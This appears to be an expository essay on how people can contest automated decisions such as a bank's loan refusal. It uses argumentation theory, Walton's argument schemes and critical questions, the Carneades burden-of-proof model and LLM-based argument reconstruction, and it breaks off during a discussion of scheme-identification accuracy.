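# Critical Questions and Formal Argumentation as a Way to Contest AI Decisions

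## What it means to contest an AI decision

Contesting an AI decision means challenging it on stated grounds before someone who can change it. Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use AI to make or recommend decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, who gets an interview, or which student has cheated. Some of these decisions rest on wrong data or a bad prediction, while others correctly apply an institution's faulty rules. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found little guidance on what contesting an algorithmic decision involves.

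Two fields of research bear on that gap. Argumentation theory, which developed in philosophy, pairs common patterns of reasoning with standard questions that test them. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research also known as computational argumentation, represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another and computes which survive. Together they might give a person affected by an AI decision a structured way to challenge it. It is much less clear whether the method would work in practice.

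The example comes from Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, a position paper by thirteen researchers at Imperial College London. A bank's system decides on loans with three rules:

1. If the applicant is employed and has no career breaks, the employment is continuous.
2. If the employment is continuous, grant the loan.
3. If the employment is not continuous, refuse the loan.

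An applicant has a job and some career breaks in her record, and the bank refuses her. The breaks were parental leave.

In ordinary logic, the rules do not quite produce this refusal, because Rule 1 gives a condition under which employment is continuous but does not make employment with breaks discontinuous. The refusal follows only under negation as failure, a convention from logic programming that treats any statement the system cannot derive as false. Under that convention, the applicant is refused by default because the system could not establish that her employment was continuous, even though nobody established that it was not. Leofante and colleagues use the rules informally and allow either reading.

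### Explanation, justification and contestation

Anyone in her position will ask why, and the bank can answer in two ways. It can reply that the system found career breaks in her record and therefore did not classify her employment as continuous. This is an explanation, because it describes how the system reached its output. Or the bank can reply that its lending policy requires a stable income and that it treats continuous employment as the test of one. This is a justification, because it gives a reason why the output is acceptable under a law, policy or other norm. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. An explanation succeeds when its recipient understands what happened, and a justification succeeds when the recipient has reason to accept the output.

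The applicant needs both an explanation, which shows her where to look for a mistake, and a justification, which gives her a standard to hold the bank to. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) describes an organisation that claims to use a race-neutral algorithm but issues a decision that looks racially biased. That mismatch should be enough for the affected person to trigger a review.

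But a person can receive both an explanation and a justification without having contested the decision. In one of the sample dialogues that Tajouri and colleagues wrote, a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%, the ceiling in its credit policy. The applicant answers that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender replies that the rule exists to prevent over-indebtedness and that it must apply the same standard to everyone. The applicant now has an explanation and a reasonable justification, but nobody has checked whether the new salary brings the ratio below 45%. The applicant has no channel through which the objection could change the result. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) treats such channels as the defining feature of contestability. It takes from Lyons and her co-authors a list of what an institution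 must settle in advance: what people can contest, who can do so, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows.

Contestation also differs from what the machine-learning literature calls recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the two by what they presume about the decision. Recourse takes the decision to be correct and recommends changes to the person, such as paying off a debt, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that the decision is wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. The parental-leave applicant's only recourse would be to build up a new record without breaks, which would mean conceding the point she disputes.

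*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to reverse the decision, and its definition of contestability requires only the first. She could plausibly meet that standard with a letter from her employer confirming her parental leave. Reversing the decision would take more, such as a policy or legal rule that parental leave does not interrupt employment.

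### What she can contest

Leofante and colleagues describe the system as a model *M* that turns an input *x* (here, the applicant's record) into an output *y* = *M*(*x*). They distinguish three things that can be challenged.

The narrowest thing a person can contest is the system's output. The applicant objects to the refusal but does not challenge how the system works internally. She does not strictly need an explanation for this, since she can dispute a refusal whatever the reason, but knowing the reason lets her bring relevant evidence.

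She can also contest the reasoning that led to the output. She would then dispute how rules 1 and 3 were applied to her case to get from "has career breaks" to "not continuously employed", and from there to "no loan".

The broadest challenges are to the model itself and do not concern a particular applicant. A regulator might object that the model's definition of continuous employment ignores every applicant's legitimate breaks from work, or that continuous employment should not be enough by itself to secure a loan.

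The choice of target affects what a successful challenge changes. If the bank only reverses the output, this applicant gets her loan, but the next parent is still refused. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes local contestability, where a user's correction affects only the case at hand, from global contestability, where it also changes how the system handles later cases. The paper's system, ArgEval, supports global contestability.

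Leofante and colleagues leave challenges to the input out of the scheme, calling them trivial because they do not require changing *M*. That is reasonable from a designer's point of view, but it excludes some of the most promising challenges for affected people. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank refuses her over a debt-to-income ratio that is too high only because of a clerical error or an outdated record. Learning about the model's reasoning would not help her much; she needs to see and correct the data the bank holds. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise rank a wrong input among the strongest grounds for a challenge, provided that correcting it changes the result. If a bank still refused to reverse its decision after such a correction, it would have to cast doubt on its own model.

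### Four requirements

Leofante and colleagues argue that an effective challenge requires four things. The system needs a method of *explanation*. The contester needs *grounds*, a reason or evidence against the decision. Both need a means of *interaction*, in ordinary language or, if the contester is a machine, in a formal protocol. The system also needs a method of *redress*, a way to correct the decision or the model after a successful challenge. In the loan case, the explanation is the chain of rules, the grounds are the evidence of parental leave, and the redress could be to amend rule 1 with exceptions for breaks due to training or parental leave.

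They place two conditions on the explanation. It must be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match the process that produced the output. Otherwise, the applicant will spend her effort refuting a reason that played no part. It should also be robust, so that two applicants with nearly identical records do not receive wildly different explanations. Both conditions are easy to satisfy with three visible rules, but much harder with a neural network, where someone has to reconstruct the reasons after the fact.

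Existing systems tend to be weakest on redress. A bank can add an explanation tool to a finished model, but redress requires changing the model or the process around it in response to what one customer said. Leofante and colleagues cite a working example in text classification, a tool called FIND. It shows users word clouds for the features a classifier has learned. Users switch off the features they consider spurious, and developers then fine-tune the classifier to work without them.

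### Why a rule gives better grounds than a list of features

The most common explanation tools output a number for each input feature rather than rules. SHAP, a widely used method of this type, splits a prediction into a baseline plus one contribution per feature. In a credit example from Tajouri and colleagues, the score is a risk of default. Low income adds 0.2 to a baseline of 0.4, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives a score of 0.8 and leads to a refusal.

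A list of this sort for the parental-leave applicant would show that career breaks weighed heavily against her. She could reply that the breaks were parental leave, but she would not know whether that answered the model's reasoning. The same list is compatible with a model that penalises any break, one that penalises only long or recent breaks, and one that uses breaks as a stand-in for low savings. Her reply would be decisive against some of these but irrelevant to others. If she could see the rules, she would know that the breaks count against her solely because they block the conclusion that her employment was continuous. She could then attack that step, which would also identify what needs to be repaired. Leofante and colleagues conclude that the rules let her object to a bias against people who take parental leave, a more powerful challenge than one aimed at the bare feature "career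 breaks".

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a compatible result mathematically. Suppose the bank lends whenever the estimated probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. Relative to the features on record, a decision is wrong if the true probability and the estimate fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Now suppose that LIME, another feature-based method, indicates, contrary to common sense, that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised the applicant's chances. They prove that even if common sense is right, this shows at most that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her record. The decision about her may still be correct. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

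The proof complicates the preference for rules, however, because it also covers Anchors, a method that produces rules. Each rule is a set of conditions under which the model's decision stays the same for most similar inputs. These rules, too, establish only that some nearby decision is wrong. The applicant's rules are strong grounds because they are the model itself, whereas a rule extracted afterwards from a black box is only as reliable as the extraction.

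In their view, three kinds of evidence would be enough to overturn a decision. The first is wrong inputs. The second is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank retrained its model many times with equally defensible settings, and 40% of the versions approved the applicant while 60% refused her. A model drawn from that process would have at least a 40% chance of misjudging her. The third is overruling evidence, a relevant fact outside the features the system uses. The reason for the applicant's career breaks is such a fact. The system records that breaks occurred but has no field for why, and a break for parental leave may carry little information about whether someone repays a loan.

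Whether parental leave carries much information about default is an empirical question, and the applicant could lose on it. She can also argue that a lender should not penalise parental leave even if it does predict default. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside and hold decision makers only to their own standards. Huang and Grote include ethical grounds, so they are less dismissive of simple explanations. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, and "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be all the grounds a person needs. The right counterfactual is hard to obtain, because many are true of any decision and an institution can choose to disclose the harmless ones. The number worth checking also grows exponentially with the number of features that the decision maker is not allowed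 to use.

### Who contests

The applicant knows things about her case that the bank does not, such as the reason for her breaks, but she probably does not know which of them matter. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who has every fact about their own life but cannot tell the doctor which one is relevant. They suggest providing case workers who know the domain, the law and the model to advise people on what to ask. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, drew a similar conclusion from interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, where people's capacity to contest depended on their dealings with front-line officials and third parties. Representatives can also bring a group challenge, which suits a faulty rule better than separate complaints do.

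Bank staff and auditors may be able to inspect the rules, test the model on many records and read its documentation, but they don't know about this applicant's parental leave unless someone tells them. They may also receive a different explanation. Tajouri and colleagues give the lay applicant a sentence about a missed card payment and low income, and the auditor one about a risk score and a regulatory threshold. An auditor is well placed to contest the model and an affected person to contest an output, but challenging the reasoning behind a particular output takes both the auditor's access and the applicant's facts. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, list differences in expertise, access and time among the limits on contestability, and warn that they can marginalise people with fewer resources. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out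 that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the institution never recorded.

Researchers disagree about who should carry the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence on a point or lose that point. In Huang and Grote's account, the affected person has to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* places the burden on the operator, who must show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. This could decide the loan case, because if the paperwork showing whether the applicant's leave interrupted her employment is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses.

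### The proposal

Argumentation offers a procedure for such a dispute. Someone first identifies the bank's reasoning as an instance of an argument scheme, a template for a common kind of reasoning. Here the scheme is roughly that a general rule covers this case, so its conclusion applies. Each scheme comes with critical questions, standard questions that each test one way such an argument can fail. An obvious one for the applicant to ask is whether her case is an exception to the rule. If the bank has no adequate answer, the question becomes an attack on its argument. A semantics, a rule for computing which arguments to accept, then determines whether the argument for refusal is still accepted given all the attacks and replies. If it isn't, the bank corrects the decision, and perhaps rule 1 as well.

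Leofante and colleagues make the boldest claim for the formal methods behind this sequence, though they do not set out the exact sequence themselves. They write that computational argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestable AI because one family of methods can supply explanation, grounds, interaction and redress. They support this with a survey of research on each part, but acknowledge that people still need to test the claim by building contestable systems that use argumentation. "Uniquely" seems especially hard to defend, since they also recommend formal verification and logic-based explanation for some of these tasks. Later papers that share some of these authors make claims of varying strength. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) calls argumentation "a most suitable paradigm" for decision support that people can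 contest, while *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) says only that it "may have the potential" to be a key enabler.

Others doubt that institutions can supply the inputs formal methods need. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Algocate, an earlier norm-based tool, requires a complete logical specification of the decision norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, which few institutions could write down. Language models can now reduce this work by drafting candidate arguments from ordinary text, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that any guarantee from the formal layer holds only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. If nobody enters the parental leave as an argument, a correct computation will still uphold the refusal.

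## Argument schemes and their critical questions

The loan applicant knows that her career breaks were parental leave, but she may not realise that she should raise this fact. The critical questions attached to an argument scheme could prompt her to do so.

The best-known schemes come from Douglas Walton (1942–2020), a Canadian philosopher of argumentation. McBurney and Parsons, in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, recall that Walton took them up to help students recognise and criticise informal arguments. Walton published the standard catalogue with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Lumer (2022) counts 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes in the catalogue.

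### Arguments that stand for now

It is reasonable for a patient to take a tablet because a doctor recommended it, even without proof that it will help or a calculation of how likely it is to help. Walton called such reasoning presumptive. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and it is then up to anyone who disagrees to respond, for example by asking a critical question. According to Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, asking such a question defeats the argument until the arguer answers satisfactorily, which restores the presumption. Even then the argument remains defeasible, because new information can overturn it.

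The doctor's case fits one of the most discussed schemes, argument from expert opinion:

- *Major premise:* E is an expert in a field F, and the claim A belongs to F.
- *Minor premise:* E asserts A.
- *Conclusion:* A is plausibly true.

It has six critical questions:

1. *Expertise:* How credible is E as an expert?
2. *Field:* Is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
3. *Opinion:* What did E assert that implies A?
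4. *Trustworthiness:* Is E personally reliable?
5. *Consistency:* Does A agree with what other experts assert?
6. *Backup evidence:* Does E's assertion rest on evidence?

McBurney and Parsons add a seventh question, about whether the expert stands to gain if people believe the claim. They would accept the conclusion only if every question has a positive answer, so a speaker with a record of lying about a pandemic fails on trustworthiness whatever his expertise. Walton and Godden are less strict, and allow a listener to accept the conclusion without asking every question, as long as the arguer could have answered them. On their account, if an applicant accepts a bank's refusal without asking any questions, the bank's argument still succeeds unless it has a flaw that a question would have revealed.

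### The refusal as an argument from a rule

Walton's catalogue includes a scheme for arguments from an established rule. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) uses a version for legal rules in a model of legal dispute, and this version transfers easily to a bank's lending policy. To apply a rule, the arguer needs the facts the rule mentions. The rule must also be valid, and no other rule may exclude it in the case at hand. The paper illustrates exclusion with a ban on vehicles in a park. Someone could defend an ambulance on duty by citing another rule that exempts it.

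The problem with the bank's argument begins when it treats career breaks as non-continuous employment, and the applicant can question that step in several ways. She can ask whether the record is right, which it is as far as it goes, since she did take breaks. She can ask whether the continuity rule is valid, meaning current bank policy and lawful, or whether some other rule excludes it in her case. She can also offer a separate reason for lending to her, such as a long history of repaid loans, without disputing the bank's argument. These correspond roughly to four roles that Bart Verheij, a researcher in AI and law, found for critical questions: challenging a premise, setting a condition for using the scheme, pointing to an exception, and pointing to other arguments against the conclusion.

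With the exclusion question, the applicant can identify the parental-leave error by pointing to what is unusual about her case, without disputing the rest of the lending policy. But in the version Gordon and colleagues describe, the exception comes from another rule with higher priority, so her employer's letter is not enough without a law or policy that exempts parental leave. If there is none, she has to challenge the continuity rule itself, which is a much bigger dispute.

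### The refusal as expert opinion

Suppose the bank has replaced its three rules with a scoring model trained on past loans. The model gives her a high risk of default, partly because of the breaks, and the bank refuses her. If the model takes the expert's place, the argument is that the model is an expert on credit risk, that it rates her a high risk, and that she is therefore plausibly a high risk. Concluding that the bank should refuse her requires another scheme, practical reasoning, which connects an action to a goal such as avoiding losses.

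McBurney and Parsons make the same substitution. They imagine an epidemiologist who advises that no more than six people should meet indoors during a pandemic and, when asked for evidence, points to a simulation. People rely on the simulation as they would on an expert, because it accounts for more factors than they can, so McBurney and Parsons apply the six questions to it as well.

The table lists the questions from both readings. In the expert reading, the model takes the place of the rule as a target.

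| Reading | Question | Target | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Facts | Input data | Does her record show the breaks correctly? |
| Rule | Validity | Rule | Is the continuity test current and lawful? |
| Rule | Exclusion | Rule, as applied to her | Does another rule exempt parental leave? |
| Rule | Other arguments | Output | Is there a separate reason to lend to her? |
| Expert | Expertise | Model | How well has it predicted default so far? |
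| Expert | Field | Model | Does its competence extend to applicants like her? |
| Expert | Opinion | Output | Does the score really mean "high risk"? |
| Expert | Trustworthiness | Model | Does the software work as intended? |
| Expert | Consistency | Output | Do equally good models agree about her? |
| Expert | Backup evidence | Input data | Which entries in her record support the score? |

None of the six expert questions leads directly to parental leave. The backup-evidence question comes closest. If the bank replies that the score rests on her employment history, she may work out that the breaks counted against her and explain them. But the bank could also reply that the score rests on her full credit record, which is true but uninformative. The field question could reveal the same error if someone thinks of parents returning from leave as a group on which the model might perform badly.

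The opinion question helps catch a different error, which is misreading what a score means. A score of 0.8 might mean that 80% of similar applicants default, or it might only rank the applicant against others. A bank that reads a ranking as a probability misstates the expert opinion it relies on.

### What "field" and "trustworthiness" mean for a classifier

A human expert has a field of knowledge and can decline to answer questions outside it, as a cardiologist might when asked about interest rates. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of a field is the range of cases on which developers trained and tested it. A classifier normally returns a score for any record in the right format, even one far outside that range, so someone else has to check whether the applicant falls within it. The obvious check is to compare the model's errors on applicants who took parental leave with its errors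 on everyone else. The bank can't do this with its own data, which don't record why an applicant took a break.

Trustworthiness is harder to apply to a classifier, because for a human witness it covers honesty, and a classifier has no motive to lie. McBurney and Parsons reinterpret it as software quality. They would ask professional programmers whether the code has documentation, an agreed specification and rigorous tests, including tests by people who did not write it. They report that experienced programmers usually find that models like the epidemiologist's lack these things.

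That check is sensible, but it would not catch the error in the loan case, because well-tested software can correctly implement a model that penalises parental leave. It also rests on a further appeal to expert opinion, this time the programmers', and McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that few people, if any, have the skills to evaluate every link in such a chain. Questions about honesty apply instead to the people around the model. McBurney and Parsons' question about self-interest makes little sense for a classifier, but is reasonable to ask of the company that sold it to the bank.

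The consistency question also changes when the experts are models. Agreement among human experts is reassuring because they have reached their views at least partly independently. Several models trained on the same loan records may agree only because those records all lack the same information. If no record contains the reason for a break, the models can all be wrong about this applicant in the same way. Disagreement between the models would therefore be stronger support for her challenge than agreement would be for the bank's decision.

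A more basic worry is that a refusal may not be an appeal to expertise at all. *Arguments from authority and expert opinion in computational argumentation systems* (2017) holds that people accept expert opinions uncritically partly because they confuse them with another kind of appeal to authority. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes*, distinguish authority based on superior knowledge from authority based on a person's role, as in "do it because he told you to". The bank's role entitles it to refuse loans, whereas the model can offer knowledge at most. If a loan officer treats the score as an instruction, questions about the model's expertise miss the problem, and the applicant would do better to ask who was entitled to make the decision and whether that person made it.

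The expert analogy therefore works better for an auditor than for the applicant. An auditor with access to the bank's files could answer most of the six questions, while the applicant could do little more than check her own record.

### Does asking suffice?

Under what Gordon and colleagues call the shifting-burden theory, asking a critical question is enough to suspend an argument. Under what they call the backup-evidence theory, the asker must also supply some evidence. If a bank refuses an application and the applicant asks whether her case is an exception, the first theory says the refusal fails unless the bank answers, while under the second it stands until she produces evidence such as a letter from her employer.

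Walton's early work followed the shifting-burden theory. A difficulty with this theory is that some critical questions imply an accusation. Asking whether an expert is reliable hints that the expert is not, and it seems unfair for a mere hint to defeat an argument. Walton, Reed and Prakken therefore proposed requiring evidence for questions that raise an objection, but not for those that probe an unstated assumption.

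Walton and Godden tried this test on the practical-reasoning scheme and found that it did not sort the questions cleanly, because a person could ask any of them in a weak sense, to find out more, or in a strong sense, to object. A weak question requires no evidence, but the arguer can dispose of it with little effort. A strong question implies a claim, which the person asking has to support.

They add that the questioner has to show that an answer is unsatisfactory, rather than the arguer having to show that it is satisfactory. Suppose the applicant asks whether any exception applies to her, and the bank replies that it checked her file and found none. The reply restores the presumption, and she now has to bring evidence against it, which she can do because she has the letter. But if she asks whether the scoring model is reliable and the bank says it has tested the model, she has no way to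 show that the answer is inadequate. The procedure assumes that each party can judge the other's answers. An institution that can answer every question with a form letter concedes very little by allowing questions.

### Assumptions and exceptions in Carneades

The Carneades model, named after a Greek sceptic philosopher, settles the burden of proof in the design of the scheme and does not leave it to the way a person phrases a question. Gordon and colleagues turn critical questions into extra premises and distinguish three types:

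- An *ordinary premise* holds only if the arguments put forward so far make it acceptable.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it. From then on it needs support, like an ordinary premise.
- An *exception* is a statement that would defeat the argument. The argument is safe from it unless someone's arguments make that statement acceptable.

An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. Exceptions count as premises, and each one holds as long as nobody has established it. Whether a statement is acceptable depends on its proof standard. The weakest, scintilla of evidence, requires at least one defensible argument in favour. Under the best-argument standard, some defensible argument in favour must have priority over every defensible argument against. The strictest, dialectical validity, requires a defensible argument in favour and no defensible argument against. Once a decision-maker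 accepts or rejects a statement, that ruling applies instead of the proof standard.

In their version of the expert scheme, the field and opinion questions become the ordinary premises that E is an expert in the right field and that E asserts A. The claims that E is credible and that A rests on evidence are assumptions, which a critic only has to question. The claims that E is unreliable or that A conflicts with other experts are exceptions, which the critic has to support. They place this burden on the critic because it is easier to produce an instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there has never been one.

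This reasoning suits a human expert with a public record. It supports the opposite conclusion for the bank's model, because the bank holds the test results, the past errors and any alternative versions of the model, while the applicant has seen only one decision. Reliability and consistency should therefore become assumptions when the "expert" is a private classifier, on the same principle that Gordon and colleagues use. They allow for this, since they call the choice of premise type a matter of policy that depends on the domain.

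### Who wins when the records are missing

Now suppose that the applicant's former employer has closed and nobody can document why she was away. Suppose also that parental leave would exempt her if she could prove it. The only thing left to settle is how the scheme treats the leave. Someone could write it as an ordinary premise or an assumption that the breaks were *not* parental leave, or as an exception stating that they *were*. Carneades then gives these results:

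| Type of premise | She does not ask about leave | She asks but has no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Argument for refusal fails | Argument for refusal fails |
| Assumption | Refusal stands | Argument for refusal fails |
| Exception | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |

The facts and the evidence are the same throughout, so the designer of the scheme has decided the case. An assumption protects only people who know to ask about it, which is a serious limit when many applicants do not know which parts of their record counted against them. Of the three, only an ordinary premise protects someone who says nothing.

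On the access principle, the leave should probably be an exception, because the applicant knows why she was away and can usually get a letter more easily than the bank can. But there is also a good case for making it at least an assumption, so that a question from her obliges the bank to look. The bank designed an application form that records breaks without recording reasons. If it had asked for reasons at the time, the evidence might exist now, and it seems wrong for the bank to benefit from a gap in the evidence that it created.

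Even if the argument for refusal fails, she does not automatically get the loan. Rule 2 grants one only to applicants whose employment is continuous, and she cannot establish that either. The bank needs a further policy for undecided cases. A policy of refusing whenever continuity is unproven would put the burden of proof back on her and cancel the effect of the premise type.

The evidence can also conflict. She might find an old letter confirming her leave, while the bank finds a payroll entry suggesting that she resigned. The letter alone would have satisfied the scintilla standard and defeated the refusal. With evidence on both sides, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion and therefore loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a killing in alleged self-defence, where one witness says that the victim attacked with a knife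 and another says that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony has priority, self-defence succeeds in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must disprove it, but fails in a civil case, where the defendant must prove it. Likewise, if the evidence about parental leave were evenly balanced, she would win if the bank had to disprove the leave and lose if she had to prove it. Carneades can represent either policy, but somebody has to choose between them. The model also defines no procedure for who may speak, who rules on a statement or when the dispute ends.

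### Objections to the catalogue

After a lecture in Guangzhou in 2004, a doctoral student named Wen Xue-Feng asked how the argument schemes were constructed. In *Justification of Argument Schemes*, Walton (2005) took the question to be about both their origin and their justification. Walton and his colleagues collected arguments that people commonly use and wrote down a standard form for each kind. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) describes Walton's 1996 formulation as "rough and ready".

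That method does not show that the catalogue is complete, or that the questions attached to a scheme cover every way it can fail. Lumer makes completeness one of four tests for the approach and finds that the schemes are neither effective nor truly justified. In Lumer's view, a valid argument should guarantee that its conclusion is true, close to true or probably true, and a theory should derive its standards from that purpose. Common use of a form of argument does not show that it meets those standards. Walton and Godden partly agree, conceding that an argument can survive all its critical questions and still fail for some other reason.

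Macagno and colleagues reply that researchers have tested and adjusted the schemes against thousands of real arguments. They also cite a practical defence by Walton and Giovanni Sartor, who argue that someone who has to act cannot collect evidence forever, because delay takes time and money, and that a scheme is warranted if it serves that person's goals better than the alternatives, including no scheme at all. This is a reasonable defence of how a bank makes its first decisions on many applications. It is weaker as an answer to the person refused, because the bank gets the savings and she is harmed by the mistake. For her, the defence works only if the critical questions are good enough to reveal the mistake afterwards.

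Contesting AI decisions may not require a set of schemes that covers all human argument. Macagno and colleagues report that five schemes accounted for 61% of the arguments identified in one annotated database. If the arguments behind lending decisions are similarly repetitive, a short list of schemes could cover most of them. Applicants would still find it hard to notice gaps in the list, because they would never have seen the missing critical questions.

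Another complaint is that the same text can fit several schemes. Macagno and colleagues acknowledge that students and research assistants have trouble telling similar schemes apart, and they suggest giving them explicit conditions for identifying each one. The loan refusal, for example, fits argument from lack of knowledge as well as the two readings above: if her employment were continuous, the bank would know; it does not know; so her employment is not continuous. This inference is negation as failure in ordinary language. A standard critical question for the scheme is how far the search for evidence has gone, and the bank never looked for the reason behind the breaks. Asking this exposes the error about as well as asking the exclusion question, and she can do it without knowing any rule about parental leave.

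So the overlap can be useful, as long as an argument can have more than one label. Macagno and colleagues recommend treating a real argument as a net of schemes, each covering one step. In their example, a British foreign secretary warns Russia of consequences for its intervention in Ukraine. This looks like a simple argument from consequences, but he also classifies the intervention as a violation of sovereignty and appeals to a shared commitment against such violations. A critic can question every step. For the loan, that would mean combining the questions from the rule, expert and lack-of-knowledge schemes, though few applicants would read such a long list to the end. It also matters who selects the schemes, because the selection determines which questions are asked. If a bank presents every refusal as expert opinion, it will face questions about its model's credentials but none about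 exceptions to its policy.

Generic questions can also miss faults that a specialist would look for. The expert scheme has no question about whether the source treats one group worse than another, though such unequal treatment is a large part of what is wrong with penalising parental leave. Peach argues in *Piggybacking In?* that evaluating arguments with schemes has to take account of social bias. Hernández (2023) goes further in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, arguing that tying critical questions to schemes at all harms research on arguments.

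The usual remedy is to write more specific schemes. Aristotle distinguished general patterns of argument from those that belong to a discipline such as law or medicine. Macagno and colleagues describe more recent schemes based on the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, including arguments from a term's ordinary meaning, its technical meaning and the purpose of the rule. These would suit the applicant, because her dispute is largely about what "continuous employment" means. If the bank requires continuous employment as a sign of stable income, she can ask whether a break defeats that purpose when there is a job to return to. The six expert questions don't cover this point, so someone who knows both lending and employment law would have to add it to the list.

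## Generating the right questions for a given decision

Few applicants will see a catalogue of critical questions, so software would have to choose the questions for them. Suppose the bank writes to the parental-leave applicant, "We cannot offer you a loan because your record shows interruptions in employment." A program that helps her respond has to find the argument in that sentence, including the parts the bank left out. It then has to identify the argument's scheme and turn the scheme's questions into questions about her loan. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though mostly on debates.

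### Finding the argument

The bank's sentence contains a premise, that her record shows interruptions, and a conclusion, that it will not lend to her. It leaves out two other premises: that interrupted employment is not continuous, and that the bank lends only to people in continuous employment. She needs to challenge the first unstated premise, so a program that worked only from the bank's words would miss her best objection.

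Language models are fairly good at recognising openly stated arguments. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified arguments correctly 78.0% of the time on one established dataset and 91.9% on another, but it had trouble with implicit criticism and complex structure. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) uses a model to draw a graph of each argument's parts. The system performed reasonably well overall but was weaker at identifying individual premises and conclusions.

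Supplying the missing premises is a separate task, argument reconstruction. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built an engine for it that works in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument, then drafts a full list of premises and a conclusion.
2. The model translates the draft into formal logic. A conventional logic solver checks that the premises entail the conclusion and deletes any premise that no proof uses.
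3. The model translates the result back into English, and a language model acting as judge checks that it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises.

A draft that fails either check normally goes back to the first step with feedback. Ryu and colleagues ran the engine on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and similar sources, about half of them written by language models. The average reconstruction had eight premises, and about 41% were implicit. In the bank's letter, two out of three premises are implicit.

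On the test arguments, all of the engine's reconstructions were logically valid, compared with 81% when GPT-5.2 did the task from a single prompt. But validity is easy to get, because when an argument is not deductive, as many everyday arguments are not, the engine can add a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For the letter, that premise would be "if your record shows interruptions in employment, the bank will not lend to you". Adding it makes the argument valid but hides the step that the applicant needs to attack inside the new premise.

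The judge's comparison with the original text is therefore the more important check, and the engine had little advantage on it. When a model compared pairs of reconstructions, it rated GPT-5.2's single-prompt version better in 48.8% of the pairs that were not ties. A human expert agreed with the model in 89% of a sample of these comparisons.

Ryu and colleagues call a reconstruction faithful if it preserves what the writer meant. This differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, which depends on whether it correctly describes why the system made its decision. Even a perfect reconstruction of the bank's letter would mislead the applicant if the letter gave the wrong reason for her refusal. The missing premises are also facts about the bank's policy, and a model given only the letter has to guess them. If it wrongly guesses that the bank requires two years in the same job, she will prepare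 an answer to a rule that does not exist.

Good results on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Human annotators gave an earlier version of the engine, from *ReviewScore* (2025), an average of 4.5 out of 5 for the faithfulness of its reconstructions of peer reviews. When Ryu and colleagues applied it to more varied arguments, it turned 81% of the inductive ones, which generalise from cases, into deductive ones. This mistake would matter for a refusal based on a scoring model. "Applicants with records like yours have often defaulted" is an inductive argument, and the natural reply is that the past applicants were not really like her. If the program presented it as a strict rule against career breaks, she would look for exceptions to a rule the bank does not have.

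### Identifying the scheme

Most studies of this step report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. Researchers usually average it over the categories, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one.

*Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025) tested how well systems could identify the schemes of arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Of the 891 arguments collected, only 441 fitted a single scheme. Two of the researchers did the labelling, and on a sample that both labelled, their agreement was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best score was 0.29 when systems chose among more than twenty schemes, and 0.62 when the schemes were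 grouped into eight families.

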